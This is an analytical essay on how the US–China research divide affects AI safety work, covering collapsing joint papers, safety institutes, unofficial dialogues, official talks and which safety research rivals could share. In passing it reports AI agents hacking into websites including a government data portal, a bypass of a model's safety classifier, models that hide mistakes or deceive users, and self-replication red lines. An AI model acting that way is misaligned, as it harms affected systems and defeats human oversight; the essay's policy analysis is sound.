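The pandemic reduced travel from 2020, and China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. Marina Zhang thinks the pandemic worsened an existing decline. The timing supports her, since joint papers peaked in 2017, the students and citations that Flynn and colleagues studied all date from before 2020, and Jia and colleagues found the first losses in 2019. Jia and colleagues' later data overlap with the pandemic, but fields with more NIH money and more Chinese collaboration lost the most, which the pandemic alone would not explain.

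Some of the fall in joint papers may not reflect less collaboration. A paper can count as a US–China one because a single scientist has posts in both countries. The number of researchers who listed affiliations in both fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. Some had probably given up one of the jobs, while others may have stopped mentioning an affiliation that might attract investigators. In March 2020 China also stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals, which the main databases cover better than Chinese ones.

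### The security case for restricting research

Some of the lost collaboration carried risks. In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported that Australian universities were working with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian government grants. Besides the finished paper, a joint project gives each side training, unpublished data and the use of equipment. In AI, that equipment might include chips that the US does not allow China to buy.

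The China Initiative was a poor way to address these risks. It brought 77 cases and, according to ASPI, concentrated on academics who had not properly disclosed Chinese ties in their grant applications. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and speaks for the people under suspicion. The small number of proven cases does not show that theft was rare, because court records omit spies who succeeded or were deterred. Still, no study has measured a security benefit, and the initiative harmed medical researchers, students and scientists with no professional ties to China.

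Funders elsewhere have cut spending on joint research with China. The Australian Research Council's funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Britain's research agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022.

A narrower approach would restrict the dangerous projects and make clear that the rest are welcome. The US and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024 with a smaller scope and new rules on reciprocity and data security. Simon and Wagner want to build on it by protecting sensitive fields while keeping others open. If Flynn and colleagues are right that fear did more damage than rules, better rules will bring back only some of the lost work. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in 2022, the year Zhang and colleagues say AI research began to split. Scientists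 have reason to expect something like the programme again, since ASPI reports a push in Congress to revive it.

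## Safety testing and safety research across the divide

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Some test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Others try to train models not to deceive users, or build tools to monitor AI agents. The decline in joint US–China papers affects this field as it does others, but safety researchers also need access to the strongest models, tests that others accept, and outsiders who can repeat their results.

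### How division gets in the way of testing

New failures tend to appear first in the most capable models, so researchers who study only older ones can miss them. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that American AI companies do not officially serve users in China, so Chinese researchers use overseas proxies. The Chinese authorities tolerated this until recently, when they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

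Suppose a team in Beijing wants to know why an American model sometimes hides its mistakes. It can collect the model's answers through a proxy, but it cannot examine the model's internal workings or ask the developer how the model was trained. It may also lose its account halfway through the experiment.

Access is easier in the other direction because Americans can download Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy expects this to change, as China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users. But two days after his article appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, so any such policy did not yet cover every developer.

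Researchers also need agreed tests, because two teams can compare results only if they measure the same thing. China reviews models before release, but it designed that review to control what the models write. American and British government testers focus on abilities such as hacking. If a Chinese model passes Beijing's review, an American regulator still does not know whether the model can break into a network, and has to test it from the beginning. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without Chinese participation, including in the choice of tests and settings.

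The two sides often mean different things by "AI safety". According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese participants in unofficial meetings mostly raise existing problems such as content rules, copyright and chip restrictions, while Americans talk more about catastrophes and AI agents escaping human control. This account is partly first-hand, but a few meetings may not represent everyone working on safety in either country.

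Outsiders need to be able to repeat safety tests because companies have an interest in good results when they test their own products. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic said that in more than 99% of cases its new classifier blocked the bypass Amazon had found. To check that figure, an outsider needs the details of the bypass, access to the model and permission to attack it. Government testers in Washington can get all three, but a laboratory in Shanghai normally cannot, so its researchers have to trust the company or ignore the claim.

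Rivalry also leaves less time for testing. Geopolitechs reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the best American ones. If Washington required a two-month review of every new model and Beijing did not, the American lead would shrink to about six months. If both required it, the lead would stay the same and both countries' models would get two more months of testing. Neither government has much reason to go first without knowing that the other will follow.

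### The institutes and the report

Britain and the US set up the first AI safety institutes after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. Geopolitechs notes that the organisers did not invite China.

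The members can test models together and use each other's tools. They ran a pilot exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore, and the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024.

The word "safety" has since disappeared from several of the institutions' names. Britain now has an AI Security Institute, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, presents the changes as a move from managing shared risks to seeking national advantage. The effect on testing seems smaller, since the British and American institutes were still testing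 models together in July 2026.

China's counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, dates from February 2025 and brings together Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and others. According to China Focus, the Carnegie Endowment describes it as a "loose coalition" rather than an institute. Two members are research bodies with direct government ties, so Western researchers sometimes wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or an official one. Chinese researchers can reasonably have the same doubt about CAISI, which belongs to the department that writes the export controls.

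The *International AI Safety Report* includes both countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, leads this review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The interim edition of May 2024 involved experts from 30 countries, including the US and China, as well as the EU and the UN. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition, according to *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026). The report gives both governments a common account of the risks, but it relies heavily on published research, so it cannot cover failures that companies find and keep private.

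Neither country is part of a newer agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

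Under the agreement, the American signatories could tell the French government about a dangerous failure in a model, which no earlier arrangement between these parties seems to have provided for. But the Chinese and US governments are not part of the agreement, so it does not require either to pass such a warning to the other.

### Unofficial meetings

When governments are not talking, much of the contact takes place through Track Two dialogues, private meetings that think tanks and universities organise. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US-based group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared the two countries' rules for frontier models and discussed international coordination.

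Other meetings are more regular. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and national security since 2019. The main product of the talks is a glossary that compares American and Chinese definitions of the same terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs, have brought leading scientists together five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed models that deceive people.

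A larger group met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, has 88 signatories from 11 countries.

Private meetings can help bring about official agreements. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the former US diplomat Sarah Beran says Americans used such meetings to suggest ways of resuming military talks, which China had cut off in 2022. The two countries' presidents agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of quiet discussion for the November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beran and Shanahan both took part in the process, so they may overstate its influence, but their accounts are plausible.

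China Focus argues that this kind of research cooperation grew stronger while official cooperation broke down. Its evidence is mostly meetings, joint statements and a glossary, which help people understand each other but do not replace running the same experiment on the same model. The essay finds that the Americans who attend these meetings have little contact with those who advise Congress on competing with China.

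### Official talks by December 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again for more than two years. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Meeting | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official talks, Geneva | The US raised misuse, including by China; China criticised American restrictions |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
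| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold official talks |
| September 2026 | New round of talks, then a summit in Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Verbal understanding on human involvement in military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next round | Testing and incident reports among the expected topics |

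Beijing confirmed the plan for official talks after the May summit, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the September round as part of the two countries' trade talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments then announced the incident channel.

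Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is still unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

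Chinese officials seem to recognise the problem. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the next round of talks had to settle: shared grades of risk, a list of incidents to report, a time limit for reporting them and some consequence for failing to report. The EU and China already set such time limits for software flaws, but makers have to report to EU or Chinese authorities, not to a rival government.

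The Shenzhen understanding is weaker still. Bessent told CNBC that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. That broader aim does not confirm Bessent's account of a specific rule.

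Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's access to rented chips. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. The administration evidently thinks that it can compete and cooperate at once. Many Chinese analysts doubt that it can. According to Geopolitechs, they suspect that safety talks are another way of slowing China down, and that Congress or a later president could undo any agreement.

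Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in the Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He suggests that Trump feels freer to talk because Trump believes the US is ahead.

### Joint papers and Chinese safety tests

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare count of safety papers by partner country. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

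The count shows that rivalry had not ended joint safety work by 2022, although the number of joint papers across all the sciences had begun to fall by then. It stops a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it reveals little about the present. It also counts a paper once for each foreign country among its authors, so a paper by an American, a Briton and a Chinese scientist appears twice.

Chinese laboratories publish some safety tests. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the company's filtering system was also running. People who download R1 get it without that filter, so the moderate rating applies to them.

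Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a broader study in July 2025. The laboratory tested models for seven kinds of severe risk, including hacking, deception and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Western institutes test for similar risks, which suggests that at least some Chinese researchers share the American concern with catastrophic failures. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so the result is out of date.

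Companies in both countries have also made voluntary promises. Bucknall and colleagues mention safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed with a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google and others in making international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Promises to test are easier to compare across borders than the tests themselves, because companies describe their tests in very different amounts of detail.

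### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues examine which areas of technical safety research two rivals could work on together. For each area, they ask whether joint work would make the most capable AI systems more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information about other technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

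They apply these questions to four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared software and computers, and evaluation is testing what models can do. They judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluation, but do not advise against trying to share the harder two.

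Each area contains easy and hard cases. The table applies their reasoning to individual examples.

| Example | Area | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI incident | Protocols | Safe | Writes down what both sides already know |
| Reviews of published research | Protocols | Safe | Uses public evidence |
| Free software for running tests | Infrastructure | Safe | Reveals little about either country's systems |
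| Tests for false or biased answers | Evaluation | Safe | Needs no security secrets |
| Checking the compute used in a training run | Verification | Unclear | Does not improve AI, but inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and defences |
| Mathematical proof that a model meets a specification | Verification | Unclear | May uncover abilities its developer did not know about |
| Standards for protecting model weights | Protocols | Unclear | Safe only if each side keeps its actual defences private |
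| Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Evaluation | Risky | The rival can use them to improve its own models |
| Tests of hacking ability | Evaluation | Risky | May require details of national networks |
| A shared computing cluster | Infrastructure | Risky | A partner could misuse it or tamper with it |

The technique in the eighth row can be very simple. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A tester who shares a test that uses such a technique also shares a way to improve models.

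Careful design can make some unclear cases safe. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. An equivalent for AI might be a device that reports only the total compute used in a training run. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find hidden flaws in them, so that neither side has to trust the other's engineers.

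Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts also worry that Americans could use joint tests to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, especially if the testers saw a model's weights or training data. Testing only a model's answers would reveal less, but would make any promise about the model harder to check. Neither side seems to have proposed a solution that the other accepts.

Bucknall and colleagues assess only the dangers of cooperation and leave the benefits to later work. Their ranking therefore shows where cooperation is easiest, which may not be where it is most useful. A shared definition of an incident is harmless, but it will not show whether a new model can attack a power grid. Tests for that ability are among the most valuable and the hardest to share. Their paper also dates from April 2025, before models such as Mythos made it more urgent to keep hacking ability secret.

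Official plans fit the ranking fairly well. The incident channel is a protocol, and so is an exchange of good testing practice, as long as it stays general. One precedent suggests that the leading country can sometimes share more. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have endangered both. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method that also reveals how to build a better model is riskier to share.

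### Whether division slows safety science

The simplest argument against the claim that the divide slows safety research is that researchers publish a great deal. A team in Hangzhou can read an American paper on deceptive models and try the same experiment on a Chinese open-weight model. Ideas that need no special access, such as a better way of designing tests, probably spread between the two countries almost as fast as they would if relations were friendlier.

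Separate teams can also be an advantage. If two groups share software, training and funders, they may share blind spots, and an independent group is more likely to notice an error. This only helps if both groups publish.

Suppose models in both blocs share a weakness that makes them deceive a user once in every 1,000 long tasks, and one laboratory in each bloc runs 1,500 test tasks. Each laboratory has about a 22% chance (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no case. If the two share their results, the chance that both remain unaware is about 5%, the same as if a single joint laboratory ran all 3,000 tasks. In this example, keeping the results private makes each side more than four times as likely to miss the problem.

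Some safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them far more useful as products. Sharing such a method helps a rival compete. A government that wants to keep its lead, or fears faster progress everywhere, therefore has a reason to slow the exchange, even though some safety research is lost as a result.

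The evidence on the other side concerns what researchers do not publish. Companies learn most about their models from internal tests, and they have the most reason to withhold the most alarming results. When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government, and there is no public sign that anyone told the Chinese government. That case involved mathematics, but a company that found a way to make many models ignore their safeguards would face a similar choice about whom to tell.

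Incident reporting is another gap. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks what would happen if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese systems. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, similarly argues that another country may mistake AI failures in general for hostile acts. Failing to report such an incident could cause a crisis as well as slow research.

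The 玉渊谭天 commentary adds that without reports nobody can build up a record of cases, which researchers need to see how risks develop. In aviation, such records help airlines and regulators learn from accidents in other countries. But AI companies do not yet report consistently even at home, so national borders are only one obstacle.

Closed models probably cause the clearest loss. When only approved Americans can study the most capable system, fewer people look for its faults. Those excluded include many of the world's best researchers, a growing share of whom work in China. Opening the model to all of them would also let some copy its abilities, so it is fairer to compare the current restrictions with giving a few outside testers controlled access, as the network's members already do for one another.

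It is unknown how much the divide slows safety research, and nobody appears to have measured how long a safety finding takes to pass between the American and Chinese research communities. Researchers could take a sample of published failures, such as new ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and record when developers on the other side first tested for them. Comparing that delay with the delay within each bloc would separate the effect of the divide from the time findings normally take to spread. This method would miss private findings, for which the best evidence would come from companies and governments opening their records years later.

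A second difficulty is that safety work can slow down for reasons other than the political split. The US government turned away from international agreements on AI in 2025 partly because it opposed regulation, and companies compete within countries as well as between them. OpenAI would have reason to release its models quickly even if China had no AI industry. Any estimate would have to separate the effects of this competition from those of the political split. The only figure available, the count of joint papers, stops in 2022.
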